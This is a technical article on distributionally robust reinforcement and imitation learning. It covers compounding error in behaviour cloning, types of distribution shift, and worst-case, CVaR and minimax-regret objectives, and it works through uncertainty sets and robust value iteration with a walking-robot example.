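# Distributionally robust imitation and policy learning: training policies for environments that may shift

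## Policies, environments and what can shift between them

Distributionally robust policy learning is a branch of machine learning that trains decision rules to work in environments other than the one that produced their training data. For example, a walking robot trained in a simulator may have to cross a floor with less grip, a driving system trained on dry roads may encounter snow, and a recommendation system may serve users who respond differently from last year's. Its methods specify a set of possible environments and train one rule to do well in the worst of them. Some methods learn from rewards and others from an expert's demonstrations.

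### The model

The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of sequential decision-making. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition kernel, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

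For a walking robot, the state might contain the joint angles, their speeds and the tilt of the torso, and an action is a torque for each motor. The reward might be the distance covered. The transition kernel depends on mass, friction and motor strength.

A policy π assigns each state an action, or a probability π(a | s) for each action. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Many papers drop γ and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest.

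A toy version shows that a small change in the kernel can greatly reduce the return. Suppose the robot is either upright or fallen, earns 1 for every step it begins upright, and never gets up after a fall. On a dry floor, its policy keeps it upright with probability 0.99 per step. The value of being upright then satisfies V = 1 + γ × 0.99 × V, so V is about 50 when γ = 0.99. On a wet floor, the same policy keeps it upright with probability 0.95, and V falls by two thirds, to about 17.

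The occupancy measure records where the policy spends its time, with early steps counting for more:

d(s, a, s′) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

Summing over s′ gives the share of each state-action pair, and summing over actions as well gives the share of each state. The toy robot spends about 50% of its discounted time upright on the dry floor and 17% on the wet one. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* that if the next-state distribution moves by at most r for every state and action, the occupancy measure moves by at most r/(1 − γ). They measure both changes by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows the occupancy measure to move by up to 100 times r. In the toy robot's case, a change of 0.04 in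 the next-state distribution moves the occupancy measure by about a third, roughly eight times as much.

### Learning from reward and from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return. The learner usually tries actions, records the rewards and adjusts the policy, mostly in a simulator because trial and error can break a real robot. Offline variants learn from logged data instead, but both approaches need someone to supply a reward.

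Imitation learning replaces the reward with recordings of an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the usual motive, which is that people can often demonstrate a robotic grasp easily, while a reward function that produces a good grasp is hard to write. Imitation also removes the need to explore. The expert need not be optimal, since the aim is only to do about as well as the expert.

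Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, applies supervised learning to the recordings, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It typically picks the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. The sum includes only states the expert visited in the nominal environment, which is the environment the data come from.

### Why a cloned policy drifts

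If a policy cloned from an expert walker places one foot slightly wrong, the robot leans a little further than it does in any recording. The policy then has to extrapolate, so its next action is likely to be worse and make the robot lean further still. This compounding error happens even on the same floor where the expert gave the demonstrations. It is a case of covariate shift (a change in which states the policy encounters) without dynamics shift (a change in the transition kernel between training and use).

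*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the clone errs with probability ε on the expert's states, and the task loss is at most 1 per step, its extra loss over T steps can reach T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can raise the loss on every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that affected only their own step would add at most 0.1 on average. On some problems the loss does grow quadratically.

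Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states reached with the right actions, adds those labels to the data and retrains. The extra loss is then of order uTε, where ε is now the error on the policy's own states and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert can steady the robot within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows linearly in T. DAgger requires an expert who stays available during training.

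Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of the loss function. If cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the policy class contains the expert, and all time steps share one set of parameters, then the shortfall behind a deterministic expert grows only linearly with the horizon, even without further queries to the expert. In their experiment on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon after they normalised the total reward.

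Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which the error in use exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This happens even though the dynamics are smooth, disturbances die out on their own, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The construction uses a pair of systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations, and any smooth, deterministic clone that imitates well destabilises one of them. The result does not contradict Foster's, whose analysis needs the clone to match the expert's actions in a strict probabilistic sense, so that a torque of 3.01 in place of 3 counts as a miss. Walker2d also has continuous actions and showed no blow-up, so exponential growth is possible but not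 inevitable, and the possibility is a reason not to rely on low training error alone.

Recent robot experiments give similar results. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares cloned policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current observation succeeded in 68.9% of attempts. Policies that committed to a chunk of several actions reached 89.2%, and policies that chose each action from an observation several steps old reached 94.0%. Older observations help partly because earlier states have had less time to drift from the demonstrations, so predictions from them are safer. Compounding error does not explain the whole gap, though. Human demonstrators pause before changing direction, and a policy that sees only the current observation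 cannot reproduce those pauses. On one harder task, Tool Hang, policies that used only delayed observations succeeded in 51.6% of attempts, compared with 75.2% for policies that used chunks.

### What can shift

This kind of drift can occur without any change in the environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies the changes that do come from outside. It divides one step of interaction into the mechanisms that generate it: the starting state, the observation given the state, the executed action, the next state and the reward. A shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. Obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule are therefore not a shift, but a change in the rule, say to two cells per step, is a dynamics shift.

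| Shift | On the walking robot | Effect on the transition kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | less friction, a heavier load, a weaker motor | changes it |
| Actions | the motors add noise to each command | changes it, seen from the command the policy issued |
| Delay | readings or commands arrive two steps late | changes it, once the state includes recent actions |
| Observations | a biased tilt sensor, a moved camera | none |
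| Appearance | a floor of another colour | none, if the colour stays fixed during the run |
| Layout | a wall in another place | depends on what the state includes |
| Starting states | the robot starts crouched | none |
| Reward | energy use now counts against it | none |
| Data collection | recordings from fewer situations | none |

Whether to count disturbed actions as a change in the environment is partly a convention. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test environments, treats the two separately. But if the motors turn the command a into ã with probability D(ã | s, a), the policy in effect faces the kernel Σ D(ã | s, a) P(s′ | s, ã), where the sum runs over ã. A method that protects against a set of kernels therefore also protects against this action noise if the set contains this kernel.

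Observation noise changes the policy's input but not the physics, so the robot behaves as though it had a different policy. Protection against altered transition kernels therefore does not guarantee protection against observation noise. Wibowo and colleagues calculate that, in a test by Gu and colleagues on a simulated runner, noise of the same nominal size reduced the return by 84% when added to observations and by 34% when added to actions.

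Delay breaks the Markov property, because the latest reading no longer determines what happens next. The standard fix is to define a larger state from the last reading received and all the actions since, as Lee, Kim and Han (2026) describe in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*. This restores an ordinary MDP with its own kernel, and an optimal policy for it is optimal for the delayed problem. But with ten possible commands and a delay of three steps, the number of states grows a thousandfold. Because delays require this larger state, a set of kernels over the original states cannot include them. A designer who wants protection against delays has to enlarge the state first, enough to hold the longest delay expected. The effort may be worthwhile for a robot that must balance, since a late correction means a fall, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026)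 point out in *RobustRLlib*.

Papers differ in how they classify changes in appearance and layout. Wibowo and colleagues count colours, weather and road layouts that stay fixed during a run as part of the starting state, lighting that moves during the run as dynamics, and camera position as observation. Chen and colleagues group colour, lighting and camera changes together as acting mainly on observations, and say that moving an object or a goal may change both transitions and reward. The disagreement is about what belongs in the state, and that choice determines whether a robust method covers new layouts. If the state includes a map of the room, moving a wall changes the state but not the transition kernel. If the state includes only the robot's own position, moving the wall changes the kernel, because the same step from the same place now ends against a wall.

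Data collection is the entry most often confused with the others. A policy learned from a log may often visit states that the policy that produced the log seldom visited. Wibowo and colleagues argue that this is a gap in coverage, not evidence that the environment has changed, and the same applies when a cloned policy drifts into states missing from its demonstrations. A dynamics shift also pushes the policy into new states, so a failure in use does not by itself show which problem caused it.

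### Retrain, adapt or withstand

One response to a shift is to collect data in the new environment and retrain the policy, or to fine-tune it on a few new demonstrations. This addresses the actual change rather than a guess at it, but it is not always possible. Agrawal and colleagues name autonomous driving and surgical robotics as settings where trial runs are unsafe or costly, and there may be no expert who has mastered the new dynamics.

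Another approach is a policy that adapts during use. Its parameters can stay fixed while its actions depend on the recent history. For example, a robot that slipped on its last three steps can shorten the next one. Gathering this evidence takes time, and a robot may fall the first time it slips. The shift must also detectably change what the policy observes. Wibowo and colleagues describe a shift that lowers the probability of a robot starting on the left from 0.7 to 0.3 and also mirrors its camera image. The first image shows "left" with probability 0.7 both before and after the shift, so the change can't be detected until the robot moves.

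The remaining response is a single fixed policy that still works after the shift, without data from the new environment or a period of adjustment. Distributionally robust methods mainly take this route, and it is the main subject here. The designer has to decide in advance which environments to prepare for. However, if the expert would pass through entirely different states in the new environment, even infinitely many demonstrations from the old one cannot determine what the expert would do there. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give the example of a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and meets a blizzard.

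## Average, worst-case and regret objectives

The policy that does best on a dry floor rarely does best on a wet one. To choose which policy to train, the designer therefore needs both a list of environments that might occur and a rule that combines a policy's results in all of them into a single score. Four such rules recur in the literature, and they can rank the same policies differently.

Let V(π, M) stand for the expected return of policy π in environment M. The uncertainty set U contains the environments against which the designer wants protection, and p gives each of them a probability. The four objectives are:

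- average return: maximise Σ p(M) V(π, M);
- worst-case return: maximise the lowest V(π, M) over all M in U;
- worst-case average, the objective of distributionally robust optimisation: maximise the lowest Σ q(M) V(π, M) over all distributions q within a radius r of p;
- minimax regret: minimise the largest V*(M) − V(π, M) over all M in U, where V*(M) is the best return any policy could get in M.

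Suppose the walking robot meets a dry floor with probability 0.9 and a wet floor with probability 0.1, and can walk in three ways. For the third objective, the table uses total variation distance with r = 0.3, so the probability of a wet floor can rise to 0.4.

| Policy | Return, dry | Return, wet | Average | Worst case | Worst average, r = 0.3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 5 |
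| Careful | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Crawl | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Fast has the best average return, Crawl has the best worst-case return, and Careful is best on the other two objectives. A policy's regret on each floor is the best return on that floor, 10 when dry and 5 when wet, minus the policy's own return. Careful's regret is 2 on the dry floor and 1 on the wet floor, so its maximum regret is 2.

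### The average needs a distribution

Fast has the best average when the probability of wet floors is below one third, and Careful does better above that. An estimate of 0.1 from a dry month could therefore lead to the wrong policy. Estimation errors also tend to make the chosen policy look better than it is, because a search over many candidates favours those whose results the estimated distribution happens to exaggerate. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann note in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that different disciplines call this effect the optimiser's curse, optimisation bias or overfitting.

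A designer with no data may give every environment the same weight. Domain randomisation, which trains on simulator settings drawn at random from a fixed distribution, often does this. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) identifies it with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. With equal weights, the three policies average 5, 6 and 5, so Careful has the highest average. But the designer could just as well have listed three dry floors (tile, wood and carpet) beside the single wet one. The wet floor's weight would then fall to a quarter, and Fast would beat Careful by 7.5 to 7.0, although nothing about the robot or the floors had changed.

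Decision theorists have an axiom that rules this out, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) call column duplication in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Under this axiom, preferences should stay the same when the possibilities are described in more detail but the outcomes don't change. Worst-case return and minimax regret both satisfy it, because repeating an entry doesn't change a minimum or maximum.

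Training on the correct distribution can still produce a policy that fails in rare environments, because training finds only an approximately optimal policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction ε of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most ε on average, so training that stops within ε of the best average return may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in most mazes the mouse meets after training, it will fail in most of them. Minimax regret training with the same tolerance avoids this failure if the policy can see the whole maze, because some policy then has zero regret in every maze, and any policy within ε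 of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze.

Another example from Dennis and colleagues does not depend on rare environments or imperfect training. One policy returns 75 in each of five environments, and a return of 75 counts as success. Five specialists each return 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each specialist. Every specialist averages 80 when the environments are weighted equally, and at least one averages 80 or more under any other weighting, so maximizing the average never selects the policy that always succeeds. Minimax regret does select it, because its maximum regret is 25, compared with 100 for each specialist. The higher average may justify an occasional failure for a parcel robot, but it may not for a surgical robot.

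### Worst-case return and the hopeless environment

Worst-case return can be calculated without knowing how likely each floor is. Abraham Wald set out the criterion of choosing the option with the highest worst-case return in 1950, and the decision literature usually calls it maximin. Crawl earns at least 5 whichever floor the robot meets, while Careful, which has the lowest maximum regret, guarantees only 4. If a return below 5 means a broken robot, Crawl's guarantee matters more than anything else in the table.

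The main objection to the worst-case objective is that one hopeless environment can determine every policy's score. If we add an oiled floor on which the robot falls at once and gets −1 however it walks, all three policies have a worst case of −1, and the objective no longer distinguishes between them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a rule called leximin that can break such ties. It compares the tied options' second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on, and here it selects Crawl again.

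However, leximin helps only when worst cases are exactly tied. Suppose Fast slides a little further before it falls and gets −0.9 on the oiled floor. It then has the highest worst-case return, even though it has the lowest when only the two ordinary floors are counted. The oiled floor barely affects regret because the best possible return there is also very low, so the maximum regrets remain 5, 2 and 5.

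Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this failure in training. They took methods that select mazes where the policy has high regret and changed them to select mazes where it has low return. In most training settings, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. They think this is probably because a mouse that never reaches any cheese gets no signal to learn from.

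The strength of this objection to worst-case return depends on how the designer builds the set of environments. If they are all close to a nominal environment that the robot can handle, few will be hopeless. A generator that places walls at random can produce many hopeless ones. It may be easy to check whether a maze has a solution, but it is not easy to check whether any policy could cross a given terrain.

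The theory behind the worst-case criterion does not require keeping hopeless environments in the set either. Milnor (1951) made an early axiomatic study of such criteria in *Games Against Nature*, and his later axioms for worst-case return are a standard argument for using it. Puppe and Schlag show that this argument assumes the best return in any environment beats the worst return in any other. If every possible return in some bad environments is lower than every possible return in the good ones, a rule that ignores the bad environments and takes the worst case over the rest also satisfies Milnor's axioms.

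*Minimax and the Value of Information* (Sadler, 2012) recounts a different complaint by Leonard Savage, another statistician, that someone who follows Wald's rule may choose to ignore even extensive information. For example, suppose the robot has a sensor that identifies the floor correctly 99% of the time, and it chooses Fast after a "dry" reading and Crawl after a "wet" one. It now averages 9.95 on dry floors and 4.95 on wet ones. Always crawling would guarantee 5, so a robot that maximizes its worst-case return would ignore the sensor. Few people would give up almost half the return on dry floors to gain 0.05 on wet ones.

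### The worst distribution instead of the worst environment

Distributionally robust optimisation lies between the average and the worst case. With a radius of zero, the set contains only p, so the objective is the ordinary average. If the set contains every distribution over U, the lowest average puts all the weight on a policy's worst environment, so the objective is worst-case return. At the radius of 0.3 in the table, the possible shift is large enough to make Fast a poor choice but too small to justify crawling, though other radii can favour other policies.

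Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to the operations researcher Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed the vendor knew only the mean and variance of demand. As *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) explains, he found for each order size the demand distribution with the highest expected cost, then chose the order size that made this cost smallest.

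The worst distribution in Scarf's problem puts all its probability on two levels of demand. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) quotes later critics who called such worst cases "often unrealistic". Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so Scarf's set includes many that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s, researchers began to use sets of distributions within an adjustable radius of a reference distribution, usually the one observed in past data. If the radius shrinks towards zero as data accumulate and the reference approaches the true distribution, the robust decision approaches the one with the best true average.

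Limiting the distance from p reduces the influence of a hopeless environment but does not remove it. If the oiled floor is added again, with a return of −1 for all three policies and probability zero under p, the worst distribution moves 0.3 of the probability from the dry floor to the oiled one and leaves the wet floor at 0.1. Fast then averages 5.7, Careful 4.9 and Crawl 3.2. The policies no longer tie, but the entire permitted shift goes to the oiled floor, so the objective again selects Fast and adds no protection against wet floors.

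In reinforcement learning, "distributionally robust" is usually used in a slightly different sense, for a policy trained for the worst transition kernel in a set. A kernel consists of probability distributions, so such a policy is robust to a set of distributions even if nobody has assigned probabilities to whole environments. Most methods for dynamics shift train policies this way, so in the terms of the list above they maximise worst-case return.

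### CVaR

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases for Fast consists of the 10% on wet floors, which return 0, and another 10% on dry floors, which return 10, so its CVaR is 5. Careful's CVaR is the average of 4 and 8, which is 6. Crawl returns 5 in every case, so its CVaR is 5, and CVaR also selects Careful.

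This average over a tail is equal to a worst case over a set of distributions. As Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, set it out, for a random result Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = min E_q[Z], over all distributions q with q(z) ≤ p(z)/α for every outcome z.

An opponent who wants the lowest average multiplies the probabilities of outcomes by the maximum factor, 1/α, starting with the worst. The new probabilities sum to 1 once these outcomes cover a fraction α of the original distribution, so every other outcome gets probability zero. The result is the worst fraction α, rescaled to sum to 1. If the boundary of that fraction falls inside an outcome, as it does for the dry floor here, that outcome's probability is multiplied by less than 1/α.

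In the robot's case, the maximum factor is 1/0.2 = 5, so the opponent can raise the wet floor's probability from 0.1 to 0.5. At that probability, Fast averages 5, Careful 6 and Crawl 5, which are the CVaR values above. At α = 1, no probability can rise, so CVaR is the plain average. At α = 0.1, the wet floor's probability can reach 1, so CVaR is the worst case. CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures of financial mathematics. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

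The opponent can only multiply probabilities, so an environment with probability zero under p stays at zero. The opponent therefore cannot shift probability to the oiled floor, as it did with the total variation allowance. For the same reason, CVaR gives no protection against environments that the designer left out of p, however small α is.

Many papers apply CVaR to the random variation between runs in one environment instead of to a mixture of environments, so each outcome is a whole trajectory. The set of altered distributions then limits the total distortion along a trajectory, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, whereas many robust methods allow a new distortion at every step. With α = 0.2, an adversary that makes an early slip five times as likely has reached the limit, so what follows the slip is averaged under its original probabilities.

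The shared budget makes CVaR hard to optimise because the best action may depend on how the run has gone so far. A popular method from 2015 adds the remaining risk level to the state and plans step by step, but in 2023 other researchers found MDPs where it returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand attribute the failure to the step-by-step calculation, which treats incompatible distortions as compatible and can therefore overstate a policy's CVaR. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α, and advise training a separate policy for each α.

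### Regret

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret measures what a policy loses by not being tailored to its environment. A designer who can identify the floor just before use could prepare two policies, Fast for dry floors and Crawl for wet ones, and have no regret. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. Across their benchmarks, the largest fall in regret came from adding a second policy, which often brought regret close to zero.

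With a single policy, randomising can help. Suppose the robot draws its gait once at the start of each run, Careful with probability 5/6 and Fast with probability 1/6. Its expected regret is

dry: 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 = 5/3
wet: 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 = 5/3

The maximum regret falls from 2 to 5/3, and no other mixture does better. If the floor were dry with probability 2/3, the average regret would be 5/3 for Fast and for Careful, and 10/3 for Crawl. Every mixture would therefore average at least 5/3, and its maximum regret cannot be lower than its average. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for choosing treatments. When the data don't show which of two treatments is better, randomising between them balances the worst-case regrets of the two possible mistakes. The benefit exists only in expectation, so a robot that draws Fast on a wet floor still gets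 0.

Randomising does not improve worst-case return in this example, because crawl already has the highest return on the wet floor and mixing in another gait can only lower that return.

Regret depends on which policies count as possible. If engineers discover a fourth gait, Sprint, with returns of 14 on dry floors and −1 on wet ones, the best dry return rises to 14, and the maximum regrets of Fast, Careful, Crawl and Sprint become 5, 6, 9 and 6. Without randomising, minimax regret now selects Fast instead of Careful, even though the robot will not use Sprint. The worst-case objective still selects Crawl. In Puppe and Schlag's axiomatic treatment, worst-case return satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, while minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version that covers new options that are never the sole best in any environment. Sprint is arguably relevant, since it shows how much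 return a cautious robot forgoes on dry floors. Still, the example shows that an error in V*(M) can change the selected policy. V*(M) is rarely known in practice, so training methods for minimax regret rely on estimates of it.

Minimax regret has a problem similar to that of hopeless environments when a policy cannot tell some environments apart. Beukman and colleagues describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the policy but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and reaching the other end earns −1, so the policy minimises its maximum regret by choosing either end with equal probability, which gives an expected regret of 1 in each maze. In ordinary mazes success earns 0.9 and failure 0, so regret is at most 0.9. The maximum regret is therefore at least 1 however well the policy handles ordinary mazes, and a policy that solves none of them can count as optimal.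 Beukman and colleagues propose keeping the policy's behaviour in the mazes that set the maximum, minimising the largest regret over the rest, and repeating.

Minimax regret can also recommend a different policy if the robot recalculates after a sensor reading. Choosing Fast after a "dry" reading and Crawl after a "wet" one gives a maximum regret of only 0.05, so minimax regret, unlike worst-case return, makes good use of the sensor. But if the robot recalculates after a "dry" reading, both floors are still possible, because the sensor is sometimes wrong. Minimising the maximum regret again then leads back to the mixture of Careful and Fast, with a maximum regret of 5/3. Beukman and colleagues show the same effect in a betting problem, where recalculating after an observation raises the maximum regret from 2 to 100. The robot therefore has to choose a minimax-regret policy for the whole run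 and keep to it. Sadler also reports the statistician Giovanni Parmigiani's argument that Savage's charge of ignoring relevant information applies to minimax regret as well.

Computation is also an obstacle. A single finite MDP is solvable in polynomial time, but Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the deterministic policy with the smallest maximum regret over a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard. Their proof converts a logical formula into a list of MDPs for which a zero-regret policy exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Worst-case return can also be hard to optimise over arbitrary sets, but it is tractable for rectangular sets, in which an opponent may choose the worst transition separately for each state, or for each state and action.

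## Defining the set of environments and computing the worst case

A robust MDP replaces the single transition kernel of an ordinary MDP with a set U of kernels, and a policy's score is its worst-case return over that set. Satia and Lave studied such models in 1973, but the form in use today comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Estimation error motivated both papers. If an analyst treats transition frequencies in past data as exact probabilities, the policy that looks best may do badly under the true ones. The same mathematics applies when the environment itself changes.

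In both papers the designer gives, for each state s and action a, a set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions. U contains every kernel formed by choosing one distribution from each of these sets. This makes U rectangular, a property most of the theory depends on. We can imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the kernel, although the adversary usually just represents ignorance about the true kernel.

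### Types of uncertainty set

Suppose that after one step in the nominal environment, the walking robot is upright with probability 0.9 and fallen with probability 0.1. The upright state has value 10 and the fallen state has value 0, so the expected next value is 9.0. A third state, "broken", has value −5, and the nominal environment never produces it from the current state. The table gives the lowest expected next value over each of six common sets of radius r = 0.1, first without the broken state and then with it. P₀ is the nominal next-state distribution and p is the altered one.

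| Set | Condition on p | Upright or fallen | Broken also exists | Can add transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p − P₀\| ≤ r | 8.00 | 7.50 | yes |
| Contamination | p = (1 − r)P₀ + rq, for any distribution q | 8.10 | 7.60 | yes |
| KL | Σ p log(p/P₀) ≤ r | 7.43 | 7.43 | no |
| Reversed KL | Σ P₀ log(P₀/p) ≤ r | 7.18 | 7.16 | yes |
| Chi-square | Σ (p − P₀)²/P₀ ≤ r | 8.05 | 8.05 | no |
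| Wasserstein | moving P₀ to p costs at most r | 8.00 | 8.00 | yes |

For total variation, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the best next state to the worst one. The value is then 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 if the broken state is excluded, but drops to 7.5 if it is included, because the 0.1 goes to "broken".

Contamination describes an environment that behaves normally with probability 1 − r and arbitrarily otherwise. The worst case is (1 − r) times the nominal expectation plus r times the lowest value of any state. The only optimisation needed is finding that lowest value, as Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) show in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

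The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, averages the logarithm of the ratio p/P₀ under p. If p gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under P₀, the ratio is infinite, and so is the divergence. A KL ball with a finite radius therefore cannot include a transition that the nominal environment never makes, so the broken state has no effect on the result. Chi-square sets have the same limitation because they also divide by P₀. In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to a single next state, so a KL ball of any finite radius contains only the nominal transition, and the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one.

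Reversing the two distributions removes the limitation. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* derives the reversed set statistically, as the distributions under which the observed transition counts would be reasonably likely. A month of records without a broken robot does not prove that robots never break, so the set should allow for breakage. In the example, the adversary gives "broken" a probability of about 0.03.

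Wasserstein distance requires a distance between states. It is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one distribution into another, of the probability moved times the distance it travels. The table uses a distance of 1 from upright to fallen, 1 from fallen to broken and 2 from upright to broken. Moving probability from upright to fallen lowers the value by 10 per unit of distance, while moving it from upright to broken lowers the value by only 15/2 = 7.5, so the adversary uses the whole budget on falls. If "broken" were worth less than −10, the adversary would do better to break the robot. Wasserstein sets suit states with a natural geometry, such as joint angles, where a small physical change should lead to nearby states.

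The same r means different things in different sets, so the table does not rank the sets by how cautious they are. Some sets do lie inside others, however. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the technical report on which the 2005 paper is based, notes that the KL divergence never exceeds the chi-square distance. A chi-square ball therefore lies inside the KL ball of the same radius, so its worst case is milder, at 8.05 compared with 7.43 for the KL ball.

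A designer can also define the set by a few physical parameters. If a simulator produces the kernel P_θ for friction and load θ, the set might contain every P_θ with friction between 0.3 and 0.8 and a load of up to 5 kg. This set can include transitions that the nominal kernel lacks, provided some simulator setting produces them. It also excludes many physically impossible kernels that a total variation ball would contain. But each value of θ determines the transitions in every state, so the set is generally not rectangular.

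### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose two steps of a run remain. The adversary has to choose a next-state distribution p for the current step and a kernel for the step after it. The expected return is

R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) × (expected return from s′ under the later kernel).

No probability p(s′) is negative. The adversary therefore does best to make the return from every s′ as low as possible, and then to choose p against those lowest returns. This works only if the later choice at one state does not restrict the later choice at another, and if neither restricts p. A rectangular set gives the adversary exactly this freedom. Repeating the argument one step further back each time, and letting the policy choose its best action at each state, gives the robust Bellman equation:

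The worst-case value of taking action a in state s is Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′), where the minimum is over the next-state distributions p in U(s, a), and V(s′) = max Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′.

If every U(s, a) contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Iyengar proves that the solution is the best worst-case return any policy can achieve, including policies that randomise or remember the past. When each state has finitely many actions, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state achieves this return.

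For runs without a fixed end, the discount factor γ makes repeated updating converge. Take two guesses V and W at the values that differ by at most c in any state. The distribution that is worst for W gives V an expected value at most c higher, and the same holds with V and W swapped, so the two minima differ by at most c. Discounting reduces this bound to γc, and choosing the best action cannot increase it. Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference between the guesses by at least the factor γ, a property called contraction. A classical theorem of Banach, which Chen and Maguluri (2026) recall in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, then implies that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updating converges to it at a geometric rate.

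### Robust value iteration

The resulting algorithm differs from ordinary value iteration in one line, the second:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state and action, find the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest expected V, and set Q(s, a) to the reward plus γ times that lowest value.
3. Replace V(s) by the highest Q(s, a).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until V hardly changes, then choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

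Suppose the toy robot that never gets up after a fall can take two kinds of step, with γ = 0.99. A fast step earns a reward of 1 and keeps it upright with probability 0.99. A careful step earns 0.7 and keeps it upright with probability 0.995. In the nominal environment, always stepping fast has a value of 50.3, and always stepping carefully has a value of 46.8. Suppose also that the floor may be wet. Water affects fast steps more, so the designer uses a total variation radius of 0.04 for fast steps and 0.01 for careful ones. The worst-case probability of staying upright is then 0.95 for a fast step and 0.985 for a careful one.

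In the first sweep through steps 2 and 3, Q is 1 for fast and 0.7 for careful, so V(upright) = 1. In the second, Q is 1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 1 = 1.94 for fast and 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.985 × 1 = 1.68 for careful. Fast has the higher Q for the first twelve sweeps, because V(upright) counts the reward from only a few future steps and a fall therefore forfeits little. By the thirteenth sweep, V(upright) has reached 8.8, and the expected loss from fast's higher risk of falling exceeds its extra 0.3 of reward, so careful has the higher Q. V(upright) then climbs to its limit of 28.2, compared with a worst-case return of 16.8 for a robot that always steps fast.

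The iteration can stop when the last change is small enough, because the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times that change. At γ = 0.99, a last change of 0.001 leaves an error of at most 0.1.

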